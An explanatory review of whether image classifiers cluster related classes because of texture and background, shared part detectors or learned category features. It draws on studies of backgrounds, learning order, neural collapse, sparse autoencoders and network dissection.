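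So backgrounds contain information about the group that a network can learn. To find out how much networks use backgrounds when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same group or from a random one. The random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points in networks trained on the nine groups, and by 6 to 14 points in networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes dropped from 82.3% to 76.3%. The test counts only errors between groups, so the drop means that a background from the same group helps a network put a picture in the right group.

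Some of the other figures are more dramatic but harder to apply to ordinary classifiers. In a worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading backgrounds and, for 87.5% of objects, found at least one that made a network assign the picture to the background's group. They also estimate that networks trained on the nine groups need the background to correctly classify about 35% of pictures. Networks trained on all 1,000 classes seem to depend on it less, since they assigned only 12% to 21% of background-only pictures to the right group.

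Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, give the most direct evidence linking backgrounds to class clusters. They erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the gap with plausible scenery and tested 35 models on the results, including vision transformers and CLIP. Six representative models still predicted the erased object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes nearest to the true one, nearly nine times the 2.9% expected by chance. Nearness here means similar readout weights, averaged over ten classifiers.

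The background alone can therefore lead a model to a related class, even when no leg or wheel is visible. But most of the wrong answers fell outside those 25 classes, and placing the object on a plain background lowered the models' accuracy by only about 12 to 16 points. Backgrounds contribute somewhat to the clusters, but the object provides most of the evidence for its class. The classes closest in readout weights are also not necessarily the closest in WordNet.

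### How far newer models differ

Newer models seem to depend less on texture. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, relied more on shape. CLIP's results in the table above are close to those of people. A ResNet-50 with modern training also comes much closer than one with basic training, so network design is only part of the reason. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that randomising textures did not make several recent transformers worse at separating objects from their surroundings. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some evidence against the trend, as standard image encoders still relied more on texture when tested on hybrids of small pictures. Training with language moved them towards shape.

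Dependence on backgrounds has changed less. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, report results on the nine-group test of Xiao and colleagues. The difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds was 6.0 points for one version of DINOv2, the same as for the ResNet-50 from 2020, and 5.3 points for a larger version. Two well-trained supervised models did slightly better, at 4.7 and 4.6 points.

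*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports larger losses because it compares pictures with random backgrounds to untouched pictures, so the losses include damage from cutting and pasting. Three encoders trained on pictures and text lost between 17.2 and 18.7 points. On the same comparison, the ResNet-50 tested by Xiao and colleagues lost 19.9.

Dependence on background also differs from class to class. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared several versions of CLIP and found that changed backgrounds caused them trouble on mostly the same classes. This suggests that the dependence comes more from the pictures than from the model. It also agrees with the finding that background features matter for fishes but not equally for every group.

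For models of 2025 and 2026, shape and background are therefore a safer basis for the rival explanation than texture. However, these experiments measured accuracy or cue preference, not how much each feature contributes to the similarity between related classes.

### Could these features be parts after all?

A defender of the parts explanation can accept most of these results but dispute the labels "texture" and "shape". A patch of fur may belong to a leg, and a rounded outline may belong to a wheel or a head. Some of the texture pictures used by Geirhos and colleagues also contain parts. Those of animals are mostly close-ups of skin or fur, but those of manufactured objects often show many copies of the object. A "bottle texture", for example, is a picture of many bottles, each with a neck and a base.

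Brendel and Bethge looked up the image patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for each class. For animals, eyes and legs were important. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks and therefore easily confused them with other birds, such as storks. The parts explanation predicts this kind of confusion between related classes that share a part. BagNet also largely ignored the forest behind a deer.

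Other patches fit the explanation less well. BagNet recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with T-shirts and websites. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Fingers aren't part of the fish, so a unit that detected them would tend to group the tench with other things people hold.

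A patch that contains a part also doesn't prove that the network has a detector for that part. The flamingo patches might score highly because of a curved edge or the pink color. A unit that responds to fur on the leg, back and neck is not a part detector, and neither is one that responds to any rounded outline. Under a looser definition, almost any feature of an object would count as a part, and the two explanations would differ only over backgrounds.

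### A measurement that would separate the two

The formula for squared distance offers a way to settle the question. Horses cluster with cows, relative to cars, to the extent that the horse-car distance exceeds the horse-cow distance. Both squared distances are sums over units, so each unit i makes its own contribution to the difference:

gᵢ = (horseᵢ − carᵢ)² − (horseᵢ − cowᵢ)²

The table applies this to a layer with invented activations.

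| Unit | Horse | Cow | Car | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pasture in the background | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side-on pose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Car only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared distance is 8 between horse and car and 2 between horse and cow, and the units' contributions add up to the difference of 6. The leg unit accounts for a sixth of this difference, the fur unit for two thirds, and the pose unit for none. In this layer the rival explanation would be right, even though a genuine leg detector exists and responds to both animals.

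To test the parts explanation in a real network, researchers would repeat the sum over many trios of classes and add up the contributions of part detectors separately from those of other units. If the explanation is right, part detectors should account for most of the total. Counting the filters that respond to parts isn't an adequate test, because a few strong units may contribute more than many weak ones.

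The method depends on labelling the units correctly, which requires a second test. To check a supposed leg detector, one can cover the legs in a picture, then cover an equal area of the animal's flank instead. A leg detector should lose most of its activation only in the first case, while a fur detector should lose a similar amount in both. Replacing the background but not the animal would identify the pasture unit in the same way.

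## The case that networks learn the categories themselves

The third explanation for class clusters is that classifiers learn features for whole categories, such as "bird", "whale" or "vehicle", and that related classes are similar because they activate the same feature. A feature for "mammal" would behave differently from a leg detector. When a horse's legs are covered, a leg detector stops activating, but the mammal feature would lose only some of its activation because the head, fur and outline would still count as evidence. It would also respond to a whale, which has neither legs nor fur.

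A single "bird" feature could raise the scores of all 59 bird classes in ImageNet, whether the picture shows a head in close-up or a whole bird from behind, while a wing detector helps only when a wing is visible. A "bird" feature would affect the distances between class means in the same way as a shared leg detector. It would also directly explain why the clusters match the WordNet hierarchy.

The labels don't indicate which classes are birds, so supporters of this view have to explain why training would produce a "bird" feature. The best available explanation comes from a mathematical theory about the order in which networks learn.

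### Broad distinctions first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed a simple network that learns facts such as "a canary can fly". The input x identifies an item, and the output lists its properties, with one hidden layer in between. The network is linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds, and the output is W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are the layers' weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between the predicted and true properties. A single set of weights could compute the same outputs, but the two-layer network learns them in a different order, and its equations can be solved exactly.

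The following table is a slightly extended version of an example that Saxe and colleagues use.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With one input per item, this table is also the matrix of input-output correlations, up to a constant factor. Singular value decomposition splits it into patterns, each pairing a weighting of the items with a weighting of the properties. One pattern has positive weights for the canary, the salmon and "moves", and negative weights for the oak, the rose and "has roots". The singular value s of a pattern measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The squares of the four singular values are 7, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, the number of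 ones in the table.

If every pattern starts at a very small strength ε, the time the network needs to learn it is

t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Patterns with large singular values therefore come first. In a network with a single set of weights, the time is τ × ln(s / ε), which hardly depends on s. With ε = 0.001, the times in units of τ are as follows.

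| Pattern | Singular value | Two sets of weights | One set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

At time 3τ, the two-layer network has learned 95% of the difference between animals and plants but only 29% of the difference between the canary and the salmon. Its output for "flies" is 0.63 for the canary, 0.34 for the salmon and 0.01 for the oak. The salmon's output is temporarily too high because the network has learned to distinguish animals from plants but can barely distinguish the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. It also resembles the errors of image classifiers, which mostly confuse classes within the same group.

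The hidden layer forms clusters at the same time. At 3τ, the squared distance is 0.6 between canary and salmon and 1.9 between canary and oak. By the end of training, these distances have grown to 2 and 2.7, so the clusters are much less distinct than they were at 3τ.

Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in items whose properties pass down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of changing on each branch. Broader splits again have larger singular values. But if middle-level categories such as birds and fish differ enough from one another, they can have larger singular values than "animal", and the network learns them first.

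Some groups are too weak for the network to learn at all. For a category of K_o items that tend to share K_f properties, among N_o items and N_f properties in total, Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

coherence = SNR × K_o × K_f / √(N_o × N_f)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more common the shared properties are inside the category than outside it. For example, it is 1 if every member has them and half of all other items do too. The network learns the category only if its coherence exceeds 1. If the SNR is 1 and there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network can learn a category of 40 items with 40 shared properties (coherence 1.26) but not one of 30 items with 30 shared properties (coherence 0.71). "Devices" may also have a coherence below 1, since Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit in GoogLeNet that responded much more to devices than to other classes.

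### Where a classifier's groups come from

In this theory, the groups are in the outputs, because items such as the canary and the salmon share properties such as "moves". A classifier's outputs are labels, and any two labels are equally different. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. If that were true of a classifier's inputs, the correlation table would have a single 1 in each row and column. All its singular values would then be equal, and the network would learn every distinction at the same time. The group structure in a real classifier must therefore come from the pictures.

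Suppose we reverse the example, so that the inputs are seven visible features, such as wings and fins, and the outputs are the labels "canary", "salmon", "oak" and "rose". The correlation table is then transposed, which leaves its singular values unchanged. The inputs are now correlated, which changes the equations, but in this example the patterns still develop separately and the broadest still come first. At 3τ, a picture of a salmon gets a "canary" score of 0.35, while a picture of an oak gets almost 0. So the theory can explain why a classifier would form features for broader categories even though its labels don't include those categories.

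This version also makes the third explanation harder to separate from the other two. The feature that distinguishes animals from plants is a weighted sum of whatever visible features animals share and plants lack. These could be parts, such as legs and eyes, or texture and background, such as fur and pasture. Part detectors in one layer could also feed a category feature in the next. The third explanation adds that the network combines the shared features into one, and that this combined feature does more than the individual features to make the class means similar.

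### The order in real classifiers

Image classifiers learn broad distinctions first. Alsallakh and colleagues recorded AlexNet's confusion matrix after each epoch, which is one pass through the training pictures. Before training, the errors were spread evenly. After one epoch, the large blocks for natural objects and artefacts were visible. Smaller groups appeared inside them in the second epoch, and by the end the remaining confusions were mostly within narrow groups.

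Malashin and colleagues used random groups to show that networks don't learn groups before individual classes only because a few large groups are easier to guess than 1,000 classes. They measured how long networks took to reach 95% of their final accuracy on three real groups (artefacts, animals and the remaining classes) and on three random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs for the real groups and 64 for the random ones. ResNet-18, MobileNet-V3 and ViT-B/16 also learned the real groups faster. Smaller groups generally took longer to learn than larger ones.

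Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes inside the network with distances in WordNet. In ResNet-50, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The clusters in the four-item example follow roughly the same course.

Malashin and colleagues found that later layers of ResNet-50 were always clearly better than early ones at separating both broad groups and single classes. Alsallakh and colleagues, by contrast, had found that early layers separate the broadest groups almost as well as the full network. Malashin and colleagues also found no sign that networks learn the groups early because these depend on coarse image detail. Their result weakens the suggestion that simple patterns are enough to separate animals from artefacts, and makes it more plausible that complex features, whether of parts or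 of categories, are involved.

The order of learning fits all three explanations. Malashin and colleagues suggest that features common to many classes activate more often, so training improves them faster. This would be true of a "mammal" feature, but also of a leg or fur detector. They found the same order in BERT, a language model, when they trained it to sort texts into 14 classes. Texts have no visible parts, so the order can arise without them, but the test doesn't show which features an image classifier uses.

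Alsallakh and colleagues found that training AlexNet to identify groups of classes helped a great deal, though it should not help much if networks already learn the categories. They added branches trained to identify a picture's group, starting with three broad groups in the first layer, and removed the branches after training. The share of pictures for which the correct class was not among the top five fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. But the branches also sent error signals directly to the early layers, which Alsallakh and colleagues mention as a possible remedy for a common problem in training deep networks, so random groups might have provided some of the same benefit. Malashin and colleagues found that extra training signals about groups matter mainly in the first epochs, and suggest this is because networks learn the groups on their own.

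### Neural collapse

Very long training works against the clusters. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho trained three types of convolutional network on seven sets of pictures, including a reduced ImageNet, and continued well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training pictures. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

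1. The activations for all training pictures of a class converge on the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles.
3. Each class's readout weights come to point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network increasingly chooses whichever class has the nearest mean.

The second change determines the angle. Measured from their centre, the means of C classes add up to zero. If each has length L and every pair has the same cosine k, the squared length of their sum is

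C × L² + C × (C − 1) × L² × k = 0

which gives k = −1/(C − 1). For 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles to one another.

Complete collapse would remove the clusters. In the earlier example with a horse, a cow, a car and a bus, the centred means of the horse and the cow have a cosine of 0.43, and those of the horse and the car have a cosine of −0.71. After collapse, both cosines would be −0.33. All the off-diagonal entries of the similarity matrix would be equal. Papyan and colleagues point out that the network would then no longer be more likely to confuse some pairs of classes than others.

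Ordinary classifiers do not get that far. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which studies the same effect in language models, lists labels without noise and training past zero error among the conditions for it. Because many ImageNet labels are wrong, Papyan and colleagues counted 99.6% accuracy on its training pictures as the start of the final phase. There is also little reason to train that long. On ImageNet, the extra training raised VGG's test accuracy from 47.3% to 50.1%, but lowered ResNet's from 65.4% to 64.5% and DenseNet's from 65.0% to 62.4%. The collapse is also mainly a description of the last layer. Parker and Onal (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some degree of it in most hidden layers, but usually less in earlier ones, where the angles between class means were also smaller.

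Neural collapse counts against any claim that the training objective rewards category features for their own sake. The labels push all classes equally far apart, so a "mammal" feature that makes horses and cows similar has to fade or be offset by other features, and so does a shared leg detector. Collapse therefore doesn't favour one explanation over another, but it suggests that the clusters come from the pictures and the early part of training, and that the labels gradually weaken them.

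### Structure that the labels do not erase

Even after collapse, a network's activations still reflect some of the structure in the pictures. Yang and colleagues recovered the ten original classes of CIFAR-10 from a network trained on five merged ones, and the original structure was still present after 1,000 epochs. They also tried the reverse, splitting each class at random into two so that a network had to learn 20 labels, including distinctions that did not exist in the pictures. Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters, one for each real class. The 20 labels had a stronger effect later, but at the end of training the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

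These experiments show that networks can form groups that are not in the labels, as the third explanation requires, but they do not show what the groups are based on. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using its 20 official groups as labels. Within a group of vehicles, the activations for bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. Those for crabs and lobsters also mixed, and stayed separate from those for three other invertebrates. Yang and colleagues attribute this to similarity of meaning, but bicycles and motorcycles also share handlebars and two large wheels, and crabs and lobsters share claws.

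Yang and colleagues found the fine structure within merged classes in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings.

### Category features in a model trained without labels

The most direct evidence for category features comes from the vision transformer DINOv2. It was trained without class labels, so any category features in it must come from the pictures.

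Finding them requires more than inspecting single units. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, the difference between animals and plants is a direction in the hidden layer, and nothing makes this direction line up with one unit. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for such directions. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list. Training minimises

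‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each picture with a few active features.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder with 12,288 features on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. They used only the class token, an extra entry that the transformer processes alongside the image patches and that collects information from the whole picture. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all, called the lowest common hypernym. They then calculated two numbers:

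- **Height** is the average number of steps in WordNet from the listed classes up to that group. A greater height means a more general group.
- **Coverage** is the number of listed classes divided by the number of ImageNet classes in the group.

One feature in layer 24 was active for 7 of the 59 bird classes, giving it a coverage of 0.119. A true "bird" feature would respond to all 59 and have a coverage of 1. Responding to even one unrelated class lowers coverage sharply. If this feature also responded to school buses, the smallest group containing all its classes would include most of ImageNet, and its coverage would fall below 0.01. Features that respond to a single class always have a coverage of 1, which is too high.

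In layer 36, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that respond to more than one class and have a coverage of exactly 1. The groups of classes they respond to include sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments and warships. A follow-up by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, adds a comparison across all layers. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units.

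So DINOv2 contains directions that match WordNet groups far more often than chance would produce. But these 90 features are less than 1% of those in layer 36, and many of the groups may be small. The whale group, for example, contains only two ImageNet classes, the orca and the grey whale. Features like these could help explain why orcas are close to grey whales, but not why whales are closer to dogs than to trucks.

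The first of these papers contradicts itself on which layers match WordNet best. Olson and colleagues write in the discussion that early layers align more strongly, but this is probably a mistake, because their results point to later ones. The class token contained almost no usable information in the early layers, and the number of features with high coverage increased towards layer 36.

A more serious limitation is that features of the class token have no location. A patch feature can be active on a fin and inactive on the rest of the animal, but a class-token feature has one activation for the whole picture. A "whale" feature might therefore detect whales, a kind of fin, smooth skin or open sea, and its coverage would be 1 in every case as long as only whale pictures activated it. Olson and colleagues traced which regions influenced the whale feature in some example pictures, but a map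 that highlights a whale doesn't show whether the feature depends on the whole animal or only part of it. Autoencoders trained on patches avoid this problem and can also find features for parts.

### Do the features form a real hierarchy?

If networks learn categories at several levels, a picture of a robin should activate features for "robin", "bird" and perhaps "animal" together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with six types of autoencoder on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma-4, a model that handles pictures and text. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active whenever the specific one was. They then checked on other pictures whether the general features really were more general, whether the specific features under each one resembled one another,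 and whether the activations rose and fell together.

They found that the features can form meaningful hierarchies, but mostly shallow ones. With a standard autoencoder on CLIP, about 2,100 features fitted into a hierarchy, and only 80 of them were at the third level or deeper. Training the autoencoder at several degrees of sparsity at once placed about 1,150 of its 3,300 features that deep, although the differences in generality were clear only near the top. An autoencoder with a hierarchy built into its design did worst at separating specific features from general ones, and its lower-level features were often no more specific than those above them.

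The main problem was *absorption*, in which a specific feature represents what a general one should. Training penalizes activity in the autoencoder, which can reduce the penalty by using the "robin" feature to represent everything about a robin, including that it is a bird, and leaving the "bird" feature inactive. Grandien and colleagues also identified a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. The results were similar for all three encoders, so they attribute the problem more to the training of autoencoders than to the vision models. Absorption could help explain the low count of category features in DINOv2, because a "bird" feature that is inactive for robins would fail the coverage test even if the network itself represented robins as birds.

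Two of their examples from CLIP show how hard it is to interpret a category feature. One feature groups many kinds of bird, with more specific features for chickens, roosters and eggs beneath it, but it also includes angels. Grandien and colleagues suspect that wings and feathers are the reason. If they are right, the apparent "bird" feature depends at least partly on a body part and a texture. Another feature groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which have little in common visually except perhaps a flat surface with an edge. They do share the English word "pool", and CLIP learned from captioned pictures. Some of its category features may therefore come from language, so models trained only on pictures, such as DINOv2, are a better test of whether images alone produce such features.

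## Do classifiers contain part detectors, and do related classes share them?

Adding up what part detectors contribute to a class cluster only makes sense if the network has part detectors. Most tests for them date from 2015 to 2020 and use AlexNet, VGG-16 and similar convolutional networks. These tests found detectors for only some of the parts that people would name. There is less evidence that related classes share them.

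### Labelling a unit by overlap

The standard way to label units comes from *Network Dissection* by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, published in 2017. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including parts, whole objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and treated every position above the threshold as active. The score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union (IoU):

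IoU(k, c) = (area that is active and labelled c) / (area that is active, labelled c, or both)

Both areas are sums over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector for c if its score for c exceeds 0.04. If its score exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

This cut-off is lenient. Suppose legs cover 100 squares in a set of pictures and a unit is active on 60 squares, 7 of them on legs. Its score is 7/(100 + 60 − 7) = 0.046, so it counts as a leg detector even though 88% of its active area is on something else. When scoring parts, Bau and colleagues also use only pictures with at least one labelled part, so activity in other pictures doesn't lower the score. A unit with a part label may therefore be far from a part detector in the strict sense.

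The labels also don't show whether related classes share a unit. Broden merges "left front cat leg" with other legs under the label "leg", so a unit with that label may respond to the legs of many animals or mainly to those of cats.

Labels for single units would mean little if random mixtures of units matched concepts equally well. Bau and colleagues tested this in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. They replaced the 256 units in its last convolutional layer with 256 random weighted sums of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a smaller drop in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). Single units are therefore a reasonable place to look for part detectors, and the ImageNet version has units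 that match muzzles, heads, wheels and legs.

The clearest counts of part detectors come from scene classifiers. In a scene-trained AlexNet, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues list 114 of these as object units and only 16 as part units. The first two layers had no part units, the third had 13, and the fourth had 17.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) counted the distinct concepts that had detectors in a VGG-16 trained on scenes, rather than the number of units detecting them. The last convolutional layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object and 22 parts, compared with 28 kinds of object and 25 parts two layers earlier. This fits the idea that part detectors feed into object detectors, although the counts alone don't show that they are connected.

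Scene classifiers probably have fewer part detectors than object classifiers. A whole car can help identify a street much as a wheel helps identify a car, so a scene classifier has less need for wheel detectors.

### A stricter test on 105 parts

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested whether filters can locate parts precisely. They used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs with outlines of 105 parts in 16 classes, including six kinds of vehicle and five four-legged mammals. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to detect objects.

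They made the test as easy as they could. They gave the network only cropped objects, from pictures already used in its training. For each filter and part, they fitted a regression that turned each peak in the filter's activation map into a box around the part. A filter that always peaked slightly below a wheel could therefore still count as a wheel detector. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates, to search for the set of filters that best detected each part.

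A predicted box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.4. The final measure was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most examples of the part and raises few false alarms. The table gives the results for some of the parts.

| Part | Best single filter, first layer | Best single filter, fifth layer | Best combination, fifth layer |
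|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 49 | 65 | 72 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14 | 57 | 63 |
| Cat head | 17 | 54 | 59 |
| Person's head | 7 | 58 | 58 |
| Cow head | 13 | 25 | 42 |
| Horse leg | 6 | 23 | 33 |
| Cat ear | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Horse ear | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Cat paw | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as present in the network if the best combination of filters in the fifth and last convolutional layer scored above 30. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. If false alarms are ignored, some combination found more than half of the examples for 71 parts. So for at least 37 parts, the network has filters that respond to the part but also to much else.

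Even some of the 34 are doubtful. First-layer filters detect little more than edges and colours, yet one of them scores 49 for horse torsos. In a cropped picture of a horse, the torso is presumably almost always near the middle, so the regression can place a good box from nearly any activation. Wheels and heads are better evidence because their scores rise steeply from the first layer to the fifth. Horse legs only just pass, although legs are the standard example of a part that mammals share.

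Larger parts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between AP and a part's size relative to the object. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads did much better than their size would suggest.

These results don't depend on the extra training in object detection. The average score over all 105 parts was 24.2 for the main network and 23.2 for an AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. An AlexNet trained on scenes averaged 18.1, which supports the suspicion that scene classifiers have fewer part detectors. The deeper VGG-16 scored 22.1 after ImageNet training alone and 26.1 after training in object detection.

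PASCAL-Part doesn't label every part, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two expert annotators to judge the filters. For each combination of the 256 filters and 16 classes, the annotators saw the ten pictures of the class that activated the filter most. If at least seven showed the same thing in the active region, the annotators named it. On average, 7% of the filters (18 of 256) responded to a part of the given class, 3% to background, and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. About 78% didn't respond consistently to anything the annotators could name.

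By this looser standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a filter, as did 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as bicycle spokes and car grills. But ten pictures per class show only a filter's strongest responses, not its false alarms. The annotators confirmed 24 of the 34 parts from the first test. Four of the ten they didn't confirm were animal torsos, for which they preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back".

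### Parts spread over several units

Counting single filters misses any part that the network represents with several filters. Combining filters raised the average score in the test above from 19.0 to 24.2, and the best combinations used about 19 filters each.

Wang and colleagues looked for such patterns without using part labels. At each position in a layer, the activations of all units form a vector. They ran cropped pictures of vehicles through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, collected these vectors, and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. Each centre served as a part detector. The closer a position's vector was to the centre, the more likely the part was to be there.

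These patterns detected parts better than the best single filters. Average precision over 35 parts of cars was 0.53 for the patterns and 0.36 for single filters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures were 0.67 and 0.53 for motorbikes, and 0.53 and 0.43 for buses. The patterns add little for a few parts, since one filter alone detected car wheels with a score of 0.86. In another test on cars, with seven labelled points such as the headlights, the patterns scored 0.45 and single filters 0.38, but a classifier trained on part labels reached 0.58. The layer therefore contains more information about parts than either method extracts without labels.

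Many of the patterns depended on the viewpoint, so the network may represent a wheel seen from the side and one seen at an angle as different parts. Wang and colleagues also computed the patterns separately for each kind of vehicle, so their results can't show whether the network represents the wheels of cars and buses in the same way.

Net2Vec, a 2018 method, covers many classes at once. For each concept, it learns one weight per unit so that the weighted sum of the units marks where the concept appears. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that these combinations beat the best single unit for most concepts, by up to 0.4 in IoU. Accuracy in deciding whether a picture contains a concept stopped improving, on average, at around 40 to 50 units.

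Concepts with similar weights rely on the same units. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped 682 concepts by their weights, one group contained dog, cat, horse, sheep, cow and elephant together with ear, neck, tail and muzzle. We would expect this if related classes shared part detectors, but the group also contained "fur" and "animal", so the shared units could detect fur or whole animals instead.

"Leg" was in another group, with "person", "arm" and "hand". When the weights came from deciding whether a picture contains a concept, "leg" moved to a group with "dog", "cat", "paw" and "tail". Those weights also separated sheep, cows and horses from cats and dogs, and placed birds near aeroplanes. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to whether the objects usually appear outdoors, indoors or in the air.

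### The filters and parts a class depends on

Only 7% of filters respond to a part of a given class, but the filters that a class depends on most are much more likely to be part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured a filter's importance to a class by setting the filter to zero and averaging the drop in the class's score over the pictures of that class. They counted a filter as important if its drop was more than twice the standard deviation of the drops for all 256 filters.

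On average, nine filters were important to a class. About 40% of these responded to a part of the class, about 4% to background, and 30% to other things, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together. Setting all the important filters to zero lowered the average score by 48.6 from its original 69.2, while setting the roughly 247 others to zero lowered it by 28.8.

This is the best evidence from single units for the parts explanation. It suggests that a few part detectors could have a large effect on classification. However, a filter that matters for a class's score does not necessarily contribute to that class's similarity to others, because it can be important for cars but inactive for buses.

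Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured the importance of parts directly by blacking out one part at a time in the pictures. Related classes often depended on different parts. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, windows mattered most for buses, and only wheels mattered for bicycles. Torsos mattered a great deal for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that one reason is how often the part is visible. The wheels of buses are often hidden in the photographs, and many pictures of pets are close-ups of the head. This also affects clusters, because a class mean is an average over all pictures. If wheels are visible in every picture of a car but in only half of the pictures of buses, a perfect wheel detector with an average activation of 1 for cars would average only 0.5 for buses, adding 0.25 to the squared distance between the two classes. Its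 average for horses would be 0, so on this unit buses would be no closer to cars than to horses, even though cars and buses both have wheels.

Size also complicates the blackout results, because the effect of hiding a part correlated at 0.87 with the part's relative size. Much of the difference between parts may therefore reflect how much of the object was hidden. The part's outline also remained visible, which may have helped the network.

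### Wheel filters and filters with several meanings

Some filters detect the same part in different classes, as the parts explanation requires. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues noticed that their search had selected the same filters for, for example, the wheels of cars and bicycles. These filters detected the part well in several of the classes that have it. A wheel filter like this would move cars and bicycles away from horses and cows, as in the derivation.

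Another filter in the same layer responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may detect a more complex pattern that people don't recognise. It could be responding to where an object touches the ground, since wheels, legs and paws are all at the bottom of the cropped picture. Neither this filter nor the pose units in GoogLeNet that respond to both vehicles and mammals can help much to distinguish the two.

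They don't report how many filters are of each type, only that the results for parts were mixed. Background filters were more consistent. A filter that responded to grass in pictures of one class usually did so for most other classes photographed outdoors. This slightly favours the view that the shared features are mostly not parts, although a filter that responds to grass behind horses, dogs and cars wouldn't separate mammals from vehicles.

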